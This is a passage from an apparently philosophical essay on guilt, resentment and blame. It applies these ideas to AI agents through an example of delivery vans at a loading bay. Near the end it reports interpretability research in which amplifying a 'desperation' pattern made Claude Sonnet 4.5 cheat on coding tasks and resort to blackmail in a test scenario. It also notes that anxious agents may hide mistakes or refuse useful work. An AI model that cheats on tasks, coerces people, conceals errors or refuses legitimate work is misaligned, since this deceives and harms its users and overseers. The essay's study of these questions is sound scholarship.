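Strawson was answering philosophers who feared that if prior causes determine every action, nobody deserves blame and people ought to give it up. Taylor (2017), in *Public justification and the reactive attitudes*, finds two claims in his answer. The first is that people could not give up the reactive attitudes for good. In Strawson's view, having a friend or a lover in the ordinary sense partly consists in being open to resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings towards that person. Anyone who took the objective attitude towards everybody, all the time, would have no relationships of this kind and would treat others only as people to manage. Strawson thought no theory could persuade people to live like that. The second is that even if people could choose, a rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism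 would not settle this.

Both claims are about human beings. The ten vans at the bay would lose no friendships by treating one another as obstacles, so Strawson's argument does not show that they need resentment to keep the fifteen-minute limit. That would require showing that the norm itself depends on resentment, which Gaus came closer to arguing.

### Gaus on demands between equals

*On Theorizing about Public Reason* (Gaus, 2013) describes social morality as a technology for human cooperation. Its rules must exist as actual social rules, and each member of the society must be able to endorse them from his or her own point of view. People who endorse a rule also take on the attitudes that go with it, so they feel guilty when they break it and resent others who do.

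Taylor reconstructs the argument about these attitudes from Gaus's 2011 book roughly as follows:

1. Resentment is appropriate only towards rule-breakers who can care about moral rules, even when the rules don't serve their own ends, and who have sufficient reason to accept the rule in question.
2. A moral demand has authority only over people whom it would be appropriate to resent for ignoring it.
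3. So a moral demand has authority only over people who can care about moral rules and have sufficient reason to accept this one.

Gaus called a reason sufficient if the person would recognise it after a respectable amount of good reasoning from his own beliefs and values. A moral demand differs from an order because it relies on such a reason. A dispatcher who tells her rival to move his van treats him as an equal if she relies on a reason he could see. If he could never see it, Gaus thought, resenting him would make no more sense than resenting a four-year-old who can't stop himself from taking a sweet.

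Gaus used a version of Strawson's argument to answer the objection that people should stop resenting one another, which would make the conditions for proper resentment irrelevant. He argued that nobody could have a good reason to give up these attitudes, because that would mean giving up most of what people care about, including love and friendship. He thought it would be as hard to argue a moral person out of moral practices as to argue a psychopath into them. He also claimed that human society would be impossible without these attitudes, because it depends on rule-following punishers. The models of punishment do not support this last step, since they require agents to punish but not to resent.

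### Whom it is right to resent

Taylor accepts, for the sake of argument, that people cannot give up the reactive attitudes. He objects to the requirement that the offender have sufficient reason to accept the rule. A conscientious SS officer might have found no such reason however long he reflected, yet people rightly resented him. Taylor borrows an alternative from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace. On this view, we may resent someone for breaking an obligation we hold him to if he can grasp and apply moral reasons and if reasons could have influenced his act. This still excuses a man whom the wind blows into you, but not the officer.

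People who adopted Wallace's condition in place of Gaus's would still resent, thank and love one another. Taylor's reply changes only who is open to these attitudes, so Strawson's argument does not help Gaus defend his condition. The change would matter at the bay, where Gaus's condition would let a company make resentment of its van unjustified by giving the van values that provide no reason to accept the limit. Under Wallace's condition, this would not work if the van could grasp and apply moral reasons.

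Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, also attacks Gaus's requirement, with the example of an imaginary, more rational Goebbels who reasons carefully but values racial purity so highly that he finds no sufficient reason against genocide. The requirement implies that nobody may resent him for genocide. Tahzib's milder examples include a man who tells racist jokes and honestly can't see why anyone minds. People are still indignant, often partly because he can't see why they mind.

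In *Reactive Attitudes, Moral Autonomy, and Rationalized Evil in Gerald Gaus's Theory*, Bláhová (2026) defends Gaus against both critics. On her reading, Gaus uses the reactive attitudes only to describe the setting in which people make moral demands, and a principle of moral autonomy, close to Kant's, entitles people to turn their feelings into demands. She argues that Wallace's condition either conflicts with this principle or, on a moderate reading, is equivalent to Gaus's. She also argues that Goebbels lacks the capacities that Gaus requires. Tahzib thinks his imaginary Goebbels has them, because this Goebbels can care about morality but gives it too little weight. She and Tahzib therefore disagree about how little someone can care about morality and still count as able to care.

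Bláhová keeps the attitudes too, but gives them a smaller role. This helps Gaus answer another of Tahzib's objections, that being unable to give up a practice does not justify it. Tahzib points out that if human beings were incurably aggressive, it would not follow that they ought to be aggressive. But Bláhová's defence also weakens the case that every moral agent needs resentment. If the authority of moral demands comes from autonomy, agents that could judge a rule from their own point of view might make such demands without resenting anyone.

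### Pereboom's substitutes

Tahzib also argues that social life would remain possible without the reactive attitudes, and might improve. He draws here on the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who denies that people have the kind of free will needed to deserve blame. Pereboom thinks we could keep most of what is valuable in the attitudes if we accepted this. Someone wronged by a friend can still feel hurt, shocked, disappointed or sad, and say so to the friend. Expressing these feelings is often a better way to communicate than expressing resentment, which can provoke defiance and destroy relationships. A wrongdoer can feel sorrow at what he did, and resolve to change, without thinking that he deserves to suffer. In later work, Pereboom recommends confronting wrongdoers with a form of moral protest that aims to reform them, protect victims and repair relationships.

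Pereboom argues that we could keep much of love and gratitude, because it does not depend on the other person's good will. A mother's love for her baby does not depend on the baby meaning well, and people can be thankful for a present from a child too young to mean much by it. For crime, he proposes a quarantine model. Society may confine a dangerous offender for the same reason it may confine the carrier of a dangerous disease, and it need not feel more hostility towards the offender than towards the carrier.

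Tahzib does not claim that this arrangement would be as good as the present one. To refute Gaus, he needs only to show that people could live with it, and he allows that quarantine might be worse than anger at getting people to punish. This matters for everyday norms because ordinary people have to give something up to enforce them. Fehr and Gächter's students said that free riders would make them angry, and nobody has shown that sadness would have moved them to pay for punishment. Tahzib cites Gandhi and Martin Luther King as people who fought injustice without relying mainly on resentment. But both led movements in societies full of people with ordinary feelings, so their success does not show that a whole society could do without resentment.

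A further difficulty with the quarantine model is that people can be quarantined for carrying a disease without having done anything wrong. The same reasoning would let the landlord ban a van from the bay because its software made it likely to overstay, even if it never had. Most people would want a rule that only offenders lose their slots, and the quarantine model does not provide one.

Pereboom's proposal would remove anger and the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but it would keep much of the rest of blame and guilt in a milder form. Someone who protests still tells the wrongdoer that he owed his victim better treatment, and sorrow over one's own wrongdoing is close to guilt. Suppose a dispatcher says to her rival, "I'm disappointed in you. You knew we were waiting." She is still holding him to the rule, and her remark could support a social norm as well as an angry one could.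 The proposal therefore mostly replaces some responses to wrongdoing with others. A dispatcher who had given up such responses would treat the overstaying van as an obstacle, like a fallen tree.

### Who gets the blame

Other critics worry about how people distribute blame. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) takes up an objection from the philosophers Kate Manne and Michelle Ciurria. Strawson wrote as if people met as equals, so that someone who trod on your foot would feel obliged to apologise. In practice, people with little power may get no apology, and others may blame them for not filling the role expected of them. Manne argues that the reactive attitudes often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups subordinate. Stedtler and Leventi fear that people will treat robots the same way. They cite a study in which men liked male robots that rejected morally questionable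 commands, but did not like female robots that did so. The result suggests that people can judge the same refusal differently depending on who makes it, although disliking a robot is not the same as blaming it.

Guilt can also serve an unjust norm. In Mark Twain's novel, which Stedtler and Leventi discuss, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and is tormented by guilt because he has learned to think of Jim as someone else's property.

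This does not show that people should give up the attitudes, since victims who could not be indignant would lose one way of objecting to their treatment. Pereboom's substitutes would not solve the problem either, because people can be disappointed in a woman for something they would overlook in a man. The criticism is instead a reason to blame people according to what they did. If dispatchers at the bay complained only about overstays by the smallest company, they would in effect be enforcing a different norm, under which only that company had to leave after fifteen minutes.

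### Telling moral rules from conventions

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. It varies in degree. Clinicians assess it from interviews and records, while researchers running experiments on students usually use questionnaires. If guilt were necessary for understanding moral norms, people with strong psychopathic traits should have trouble telling which acts are morally wrong.

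Psychologists have tested this with a task Elliot Turiel developed for children. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, the experimenter describes a moral transgression, such as hitting another child, or a conventional one, such as talking in class without raising a hand. Participants say whether the act is wrong, why, and whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, but that talking would be fine.

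In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to twenty patients in British secure hospitals, ten with high psychopathy scores and ten without. Each heard eight stories set in a school, four about moral transgressions, such as smashing the piano, and four about conventional ones, such as a boy wearing a skirt. The patients with high scores tended not to distinguish between the two kinds, and they seldom mentioned the victim's welfare. Oddly, as *Psychopaths and blame* points out, they tended to deny that any of the acts would be acceptable, whoever permitted them, rather than treat hitting as a mere breach of convention. One explanation is that they lacked empathy, so a victim's suffering did not strike them as a special reason against an act. Blair also suggested that they may have wanted to show how seriously they took rules because they hoped for release.

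In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 imprisoned offenders to sort acts into moral and conventional wrongs. They told the offenders how many of each there were, so calling everything a moral wrong would no longer make a good impression. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the offenders sorted the acts, although IQ and some individual features of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

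Results from younger offenders are mixed. In *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, Dolan and Fullam (2010) gave Blair's stories to 115 boys in secure institutions in England. Boys with high, medium and low psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional transgressions about equally well under the normal rules. When the teacher in the story permitted the act, the high scorers distinguished them less well than the medium scorers did. A general inability to understand morality should have produced a larger and more consistent difference. The problem may be narrower, since *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening others much more than about physically hurting them.

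### Knowing a rule and keeping it

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) say others have taken such findings to reveal a "puzzling dissociation" between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour. This is less puzzling if people can know a norm without being moved by it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues gave 102 students a set of dilemmas, some of which involved harming one person to help several. They asked whether the act was acceptable and whether the student would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The cases were imaginary, so the answers show only what the students expected they would do.

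The distinction also affects Gaus's argument, because his first condition for resentment is the capacity to care about a moral rule even when it does not serve one's ends. Someone who sorted every act on Aharoni's list correctly might still lack this capacity, just as a driver may know the speed limit but obey it only near cameras.

Games played for money provide some evidence about conduct, but the results have been inconsistent, according to *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. One early experiment found that men with strong psychopathic traits defected no more than others, while later ones found less cooperation among such men, including prisoners. The make-up of the group may also matter. In *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019) divided 190 students into small groups, some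 made up of low scorers on psychopathic traits and others in which half the players had high scores. Groups with more high scorers cooperated less.

In *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) picked 31 high scorers and 29 low scorers on a psychopathy scale from 448 male students and had them play forty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. High scorers retaliated more often, defecting 78 per cent of the time when their partner had just defected, compared with 68 per cent for low scorers. When the partner had not just defected, high scorers defected 42 per cent of the time and low scorers 45 per cent. Balbuena and colleagues suggest that people high in psychopathy may deter defection by punishing it harshly. However, the players may only have been protecting themselves, and the researchers did not ask about their motives. The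 test comparing retaliation also counted rounds instead of people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. And the "high" scorers were hardly people without guilt, since they averaged 66 on a scale from 26 to 104, barely above the midpoint.

Balbuena and colleagues then put these defection rates into a simulated population, together with tit-for-tat, a simple rule without feelings that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat began with 5 per cent of the population and drove out both human strategies in all fifty runs. But this result probably depends on how the simulation pairs the players. If they had met in proportion to their numbers, the published payoffs imply that tit-for-tat would have earned about 79 points at the start and high scorers nearly 81, so tit-for-tat's share of the population would have shrunk. A reciprocal rule without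 feelings can do very well, but only if the players using it meet each other often enough.

In all these repeated games, the partner sees every defection and can answer it, so the results are weak evidence about whether people without guilt would keep a norm that nobody could enforce. Games played only once come closer to testing this. *Take the Money and Run* describes an experiment in which students who scored high on one marker of psychopathy, a ruthless self-interest, were less likely to return cooperation when they moved second. A second player in such a game is like agent A after B has left the bay. The result fits Frank's theory, which predicts that guilt should matter most at this point. But the students differed in how much they wanted to win as well as in how guilty they would feel, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of these explains the result.

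### Coeckelbergh's psychopathic robots

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applied the comparison to machines in *Moral appearances* (2010). He argued that if morality depends on emotions, nobody can yet build a moral robot, because robots lack the consciousness, mental states and feelings that emotions require. Engineers could at most program robots to follow rules, and such robots would be "psychopathic" and dangerous because they would lack full moral agency.

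Coeckelbergh's "psychopathic" robot would follow its rules without caring about the reasons for them, so it would be most dangerous in situations its rules didn't cover. Suppose a van has to leave after fifteen minutes, and a porter's sleeve is caught in the tail-lift when the time is up. A human driver would stop at once despite the limit, because the porter's alarm would alarm him too. A driverless van whose only rule was to leave on time would drive off. The word "psychopathic" is misleading here, since psychopaths are dangerous largely because they break rules they seem to understand.

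But a van does not need to feel alarm to stay where it is. Its designers could make it give great weight to not hurting anyone and to watching for signs that it might hurt someone. Blair proposed that children learn to avoid harming others because other people's distress upsets them. A machine can learn in other ways which acts cause harm, for example from written descriptions of accidents. The evidence on psychopaths suggests that people can also know a good deal about moral wrongs without normal guilt. Many psychopaths lack enough concern for others to hold back when they want something.

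The comparison between psychopaths and machines fails here because a psychopath may want money, sex, status or excitement as much as anyone else, and has less to restrain him from taking them. A machine has no such desires unless its designers or its training gave it some. Without them, it has no selfish temptation for guilt to overcome. But an unselfish goal can also tempt an agent. The insulin van would push past the queue as readily as a greedy van if its owner had made it care only about its patients.

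Psychopaths are also a poor model of an agent without reactive attitudes, because many of them seem quick to anger. In the research that Balbuena and colleagues review, people with stronger psychopathic traits were more inclined to take revenge. Someone who resents every injury to himself but feels no guilt about the injuries he causes is close to the moral solipsist whom Strawson could barely imagine. The vans would feel neither guilt nor resentment, so they would have no grudges to pursue, but also no anger to make them enforce the limit.

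Coeckelbergh's own solution was to build robots that learn to *appear* to have emotions and to be fully moral. He thought this less troubling than it sounds, because nobody can directly observe another person's feelings, so human morality relies on appearances too. Language models can already produce such appearances. But superficial charm is one of the signs of psychopathy, and a robot that displayed concern without acting on it would resemble a psychopath more than a robot that simply followed rules would.

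## Functional versions of guilt and blame in companies and machines

Functional guilt is an internal state that registers a wrong and changes what the agent does later, whether or not the agent feels anything. An agent might feel nothing and still behave in every way as a guilty person should. A robot that looks sorry but carries on as before shows the signs of guilt without its effects. Companies are a good place to look for functional guilt because people have long blamed them, and few think a company has feelings beyond those of the people in it.

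### A company that finds itself at fault

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, imagine Acme, a chemicals manufacturer that aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible. Its employees act on these aims at work whether or not they share them. A rival, B-Corp, accuses Acme of polluting a river. A quick inquiry finds that Acme's new production line lacks some safety measures and is using more solvent than it should. The board votes to accept responsibility. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant, donates to environmental causes, and starts assessing the damage in order to repair it. Employees become more careful with chemicals, some without deciding to.

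All this could happen without anyone at Acme feeling guilty. The directors may vote according to the company's commitments rather than their own opinions, and many employees may think the accusation is false. Björnsson and Hess conclude that Acme itself has the "moral equivalent" of guilt. It can have an equivalent of indignation too. If the consultant finds that B-Corp polluted the river and accused Acme to escape blame, Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the evidence and considers how to retaliate.

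Their argument runs:

1. Full moral agency may require the capacities that go with guilt and indignation.
2. If it does, it requires what these attitudes do, not how they feel.
3. A company's policies, staff and culture can do the same things.
4. So a company can have whatever moral agency requires of these attitudes.

Björnsson and Hess argue only that if a company can have beliefs and desires of its own, it can also have equivalents of guilt and indignation. Anyone who finds corporate guilt absurd can treat the argument as a reason to deny that companies have beliefs.

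They explain what guilt does by drawing on the philosopher Paul Russell, who compares people incapable of moral emotion to people incapable of fear. Someone without fear may know that a cliff edge is dangerous and still walk too close to it. Guilt similarly keeps a person's attention on the wrong when other matters compete for it, and moves him to put it right without first working out whether he will benefit. Acme can direct attention by giving authority to people who are good at spotting likely violations. A policy of compensating anyone it harms can provide the direct motivation, if employees follow it without asking each time what the company stands to gain. The board may have adopted the policy partly to protect Acme's image, but people's capacity for guilt may also have evolved because it benefited them.

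Whether Acme's guilt is real in this sense depends on what it does when the policy is expensive and nobody is watching. If it compensates a fisherman who would never have traced his losses to the factory, concern for its image does not explain the payment.

Indignation also seems to include a demand that the offender suffer. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company changing its values comes into conflict with its own habits, and that this unwelcome disruption can satisfy the demand as well as pain can. This is hard to accept, since a company may go through much the same disruption when it replaces its accounting software. Their better reply is that an agent with the right motivation and attention is a suitable target of indignation whether or not it can suffer.

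A more serious problem with applying the example to machines is that Acme's directors and employees have feelings, even if none of them feels guilty about the river. They know what it is like to be ill, and the public outcry makes some of them more careful. So the example shows that a company can act guilty when its members don't feel guilty, but not that it could do so if its members felt nothing.

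### From companies to machines

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) regards a company as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. In his view, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls what it does. Well-organised companies can make such judgements through compliance departments and ethics committees. Outsiders can challenge these companies with reasons and get reasons back. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet the same conditions.

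List's conditions do not mention guilt, but they require much of what Björnsson and Hess mean by its moral equivalent. A van that judged its overstay wrong and did nothing about it would fail List's conditions, because it would not be responding appropriately.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that AI agents differ too much from companies for corporate responsibility to be a useful model. List acknowledges one difference, which is that people are parts of a company but usually only design or operate an AI system. A critic could therefore say that companies respond to reasons only because their members do. List answers that it doesn't matter how a company responds to reasons, and that a machine would just need another way to do so.

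Acme can reform itself because the people who rewrite its policies belong to it. But if only the manufacturer can change the software of a van at the bay, and the manufacturer's engineers read the complaints and decide what to correct, any functional guilt belongs to the manufacturer. The van has functional guilt only if something in it registers the wrong and changes what the van does next.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, argues that this condition is too demanding. A company that sends an ordinary van to a loading bay could meet the condition more easily by accepting liability than by building a moral agent.

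People seem willing to judge humans, companies and robots by similar standards. Stuart and Kneer told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence. On average, participants rated the act about equally wrong in each case. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected their ratings much more. People might still doubt that a robot could regret what it did.

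### Machine guilt

Zac Cogley, the philosopher who wrote the essay on punishing robots in The Gradient, gives the most explicit definition of functional guilt in a machine. He requires three things:

- The robot can represent that it has done something wrong within its area of work.
- It can represent how serious the wrong was.
- These representations cause it to revise its view of which actions are right or wrong.

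None of these requires pain. Cogley expects that engineers could build robots that monitor their own condition without feeling anything unpleasant, since even in people the sensory side of pain can occur without the unpleasantness.

A simple system that Cogley mentions shows how much the third requirement adds. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues wrote software for simulated military aircraft that included a number called guilt. The number rises when a strike does more damage to civilians than the software had estimated. As it passes set thresholds, the software disables more of the aircraft's weapons, until none is left. The system detects harm, measures how bad it was, and changes what the aircraft can do next, but it does not revise its criteria for which strikes are wrong.

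### Must a robot that learns from criticism have guilt?

Cogley thinks that useful robots will need machine guilt. He calls this the Design Argument, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Human behaviour is too varied and inventive for a fixed list of rules, so a robot that works well among people must learn from experience.
2. When people face a new situation, much of what they learn about how to behave comes from moral criticism and the threat of rejection.
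3. So the robot must be able to interpret criticism and respond to it properly.
4. The robot will sometimes do wrong, so it needs something that prompts it to revise its view of what it may do.
5. In people, guilt does this work. Other people's blame prompts guilt, and guilt prompts the revision.
6. So the robot needs machine guilt.

The final step depends on what machine guilt means. Cogley first describes it as whatever internal state prompts the revision. The conclusion then follows, but it is a very weak claim, because even a spam filter that adjusts itself when a user moves a message out of the spam folder would have machine guilt. His three-part definition requires much more, but the argument does not show that a robot needs all three parts. A van that loses three points for every complaint can learn to overstay less often without representing that it wronged anyone.

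A better reason to want all three is that criticism is often mistaken, so a robot that learns from all of it will learn some of the wrong lessons. Suppose a dispatcher complains because a robot van wouldn't let her van jump the queue. If the robot has learned only to avoid complaints, it will give way next time. To disregard the complaint, it needs its own view of whether it did anything wrong. It also needs to judge seriousness, because one complaint from a porter with a crushed foot should change its behaviour more than three complaints about a late departure. Machine guilt is therefore most useful for deciding which criticism to learn from and how much to learn from it.

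Cogley ends by asking why anyone should build a robot that has to be punished before it feels machine guilt, when telling it about the wrong could have the same effect. He thinks the answer depends on how closely people want to follow their existing practice. The Design Argument gives no reason to prefer punishment, since a van that responds to a justified complaint already has the information it needs.

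### Guilt as a subtraction

Other researchers have treated guilt as a cost that an agent takes into account before it acts. Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, starts from a norm of fairness on which an outcome is as good as the payoff of whoever does worst in it. An agent's guilt is then

κ × (the best worst-off payoff it could have brought about, given what the other did − the actual worst-off payoff),

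where κ measures how sensitive the agent is to the norm. The agent subtracts this guilt from its own payoff and chooses whatever leaves it with the most.

At the bay, an agent that overstays while the other leaves gets 5, and the other gets 0. If it had left too, the lowest payoff would have been 3, so its guilt is 3κ. It prefers to leave if κ is above 2/3, because 5 − 3κ is then less than 3. If both overstay, each has zero guilt, because leaving alone would have reduced the lowest payoff from 1 to 0.

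| | The other leaves on time | The other overstays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves on time | 3 | 0 − κ |
| The agent overstays | 5 − 3κ | 1 |

Guilt of this kind turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, so it does not guarantee cooperation. When κ is 1, the agent does better to leave only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to leave as well. Cooperation is therefore hard to start, as Gaus pointed out.

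The top right cell is also odd. The formula assigns guilt to an agent that leaves on time while the other takes advantage of it, because the agent has made the worst-off party, itself, worse off. Most people would call that feeling annoyance, or perhaps regret. As with human guilt, the prospect of this guilt discourages wrongdoing, but the formula does not reliably identify who has done wrong.

Lorini and a colleague also simulated agents with different values of κ that played the repeated game and learned from one another's past choices. The more sensitive agents gained more in the long run, and fairly high levels of sensitivity evolved. So a van could benefit over time from a tendency that reduces its payoff on any single day.

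### Praise and blame on BridgeWorld

Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, built agents that learn from one another's praise and blame. A hundred of them live in a simulated world called BridgeWorld, on an island without food. Every day, each agent crosses a bridge to one of four other islands, only one of which has food. Each agent has a one-in-ten chance of falling into the water, and one that falls drowns unless another agent on the same bridge rescues it. A rescuer may drown too, and the risk depends on the current. Agents can also ask others where the food is, and beg for food when hungry.

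Stenseke gives each agent three traits, courage, generosity and honesty, represented as numbers between −1 and 1. They determine whether the agent attempts a rescue, shares its food and tells the truth. After each response to another agent, the agent adjusts the relevant trait according to what it counts as a success. One type considers only its own food and safety. A second type counts praise as a success and blame as a failure. Other agents praise it for rescuing, sharing and telling the truth, and blame it for refusing or lying. A third type combines selfish and selfless aims. New agents replace those that die, and most take the average of two other agents' traits.

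Stenseke ran each version ten times, for 1,000 days, with every agent in a run being of the same type. (The published death rates are one-fifth of the figures below.)

| What the agents learned from | Average deaths a day among 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Their own food and safety | 15.2 |
| Nothing; traits changed only as agents died and new ones replaced them | 12.3 |
| Praise and blame | 11.1 |
| A mixture of selfish and selfless aims | 9.2 |

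Agents that learned from praise and blame did better than selfish ones. They also did slightly better than agents that learned nothing, but that difference could easily be due to chance, because the results without learning varied so much from run to run. Stenseke attributes the disappointing result to how agents praised and blamed one another. They blamed anyone who ignored a drowning agent, however strong the current, so agents learned to attempt hopeless rescues in which both agents drowned. They also learned to give away food they needed themselves.

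The agents could not question this criticism. An agent that nearly drowned could not reply that the water had been too dangerous, or conclude that the blame was unfair. The agents learned from blame, as the Design Argument requires, but they lacked the judgement to learn good lessons from it. If people blame delivery vans for every delay, including delays that protect pedestrians, the vans could learn bad lessons too.

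### When guilt pays

A van's guilt might also benefit vans that have none. Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts, The Anh Han and a colleague studied this problem in 2017 with a model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents in the model counted their own transgressions. Once the count reached a threshold, a guilt-prone agent had to relieve its guilt in a way that reduced its own payoff, such as apologising or punishing itself. If agents did this regardless of how their partners behaved, agents without guilt took over and cooperation did not emerge. Cooperation could thrive if agents relieved their guilt only when partners that had also defected relieved theirs.

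The bay's payoffs show why the condition matters. Suppose two vans overstay on the first day. One is guilt-prone, so it then goes to the back of the queue, which loses it three parcels, and leaves on time from the next day. If the other isn't guilt-prone and keeps overstaying, the guilt-prone van gets 1 − 3 = −2 on the first day and nothing afterwards, while the other gets 5 a day from the second day.

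Now suppose that the van makes amends only if its partner does. With a guiltless partner, it keeps overstaying, and each van gets 1 parcel a day. Two guilt-prone vans each get −2 on the first day and 3 on every later day. After three days, each has 4 parcels, while two guiltless vans would have 3 each. So guilt-prone pairs do better than guiltless pairs only if the vans meet at least three times.

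Making amends also has to lose a van enough parcels that it can't gain by apologizing insincerely. A van could keep overstaying and go to the back of the queue every day to keep its partner cooperating. It would get 5 parcels a day from overstaying and lose 3 by making amends, leaving it with 2, fewer than the 3 it could get by reforming. If making amends lost it only one parcel, it would be left with 4 and would do better by apologizing insincerely than by reforming. Frank's requirement that emotions be hard to fake has the same purpose.

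Guilt that depends on the partner's guilt requires an agent to find out what its partner is like, which may itself lower the agent's payoff. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) extends the model to compare this social guilt with a non-social kind that depends only on the agent's own record. It finds that both kinds can survive more widely when agents deal mainly with their neighbours in a network than when any agent may meet any other. Guilt-prone agents then form clusters and cooperate mostly with one another, which protects them from exploitation. A company that wanted to build guilt into its vans would therefore have to consider which other vans they would meet.

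### Does guilt have to be felt?

Guilt in all these models is a number or a rule. Many philosophers think this leaves out something important, because a moral agent has to be conscious. Semler (2025) lists several versions of this view in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Some philosophers hold that deliberation requires consciousness, others that moral judgement does, and others that nobody can understand moral wrongness without having experienced moral emotions. One of these philosophers calls algorithms "moral zombies".

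Semler distinguishes two senses of "conscious." A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. It is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, memory and other mental processes. Semler agrees that moral agents need access consciousness but argues that they don't need phenomenal consciousness. Semler considers four capacities that moral agency is supposed to require (acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality) and tries to show that none of them depends on feeling.

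Acting for reasons requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard, or intend to raise her arm, without any special feeling of wanting or intending. Most leading theories define these states by what they represent or what they cause. On these theories, a system whose states represent and cause the right things could act intentionally without feeling anything.

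The examples all come from conscious people, though, so one could object that an unfelt belief counts as a belief only because the person who holds it could bring it to mind and has other states that she does feel. Semler can reply that the leading theories include no such condition. But their defenders may never have needed one, because until recently nothing without consciousness came close to having beliefs.

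Some moral concepts may also be hard to learn without conscious experience. A machine could probably learn what equality is without it, but pain seems different. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that it is wrong to hurt others, so having the concept of pain does not require having felt physical pain. But these people have felt other kinds of distress, and an unconscious machine would never have felt any.

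The objection is stronger for guilt than for belief, as Björnsson and Hess recognise. Many people think of guilt as a feeling, and its unpleasantness seems to stop calculation and keep attention on the wrong. Björnsson and Hess answer that if something else can do these jobs, the sceptic must say what else the feeling is needed for. It is hard to think of anything in the case of the fifteen-minute limit, since a van that registers its overstay, makes amends and leaves earlier the next day supports the norm just as well if it feels nothing.

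A victim may want more than this. Imagine that a dispatcher lost her slot because a rival's van overstayed, and that the rival is a philosopher's zombie, a being that functions exactly like a person but has no experience. He apologises, looks miserable and never does it again. If she later learned that he had felt nothing, she might feel cheated, although she could not name anything he had failed to do. This suggests that people care about remorse for its own sake as well as for what it achieves. The zombie may still have been answerable for the overstay.

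In a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that a machine without consciousness can still be a moral agent but cannot fill certain roles in the moral community. One of these may be the role of the penitent whom a victim forgives. In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) goes further, arguing that sophisticated machines could be proper objects of reactive attitudes such as love even if they were not conscious.

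Semler's thesis also argues that language models and reinforcement-learning systems, as of January 2025, were not moral agents because they had no mental states and so could not act intentionally. In Semler's view, a lack of feelings would not by itself have ruled them out. If a delivery van also has no mental states, it has no more guilt than a thermostat, however well it corrects its mistakes.

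### Mistakes and emotions in language models

Some developers now tell their models how to treat their own mistakes. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic asks Claude to care about the consequences of what it does, take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. This is close to functional guilt without the pain. Leaving out the pain is practical, because an anxious agent may hide its mistakes or refuse useful work for fear of making more.

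In April 2026, a team at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular emotions. The team found them by recording the model's activity as it wrote stories about characters with those emotions. Artificially strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve and to resort to blackmail in a test scenario, while strengthening the pattern for calm made both less likely. The patterns therefore affect the model's actions as well as its wording. The researchers called them functional emotions and did not claim that the model feels anything.

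A pattern inside a model would count as functional guilt only if it became active because the model had registered a wrong of its own, and not just because someone was talking about guilt. It would also have to lead the model to put things right or act differently later. Researchers could test this by giving a model evidence that it had misled a user, then weakening the pattern to see whether the model became less likely to admit it.

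Even a positive result would not show whether the model felt guilty, since the pattern could have the same effects either way. Asking the model would not help much, because it learned to talk about guilt from people who feel it, and developers then trained it to talk about its mistakes in a particular tone. It might sound calm or remorseful whatever was going on inside it.

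## What happens when AI agents sanction one another

Suppose an eleventh van overstays at the loading bay because nobody has told it about the fifteen-minute limit, and other vans hold it up at the next junction. This sanction gives the van information, because it can work out that the bay has a rule about long stays. The sanction also gives the van an incentive to leave sooner, because it lost deliveries and could lose them again.

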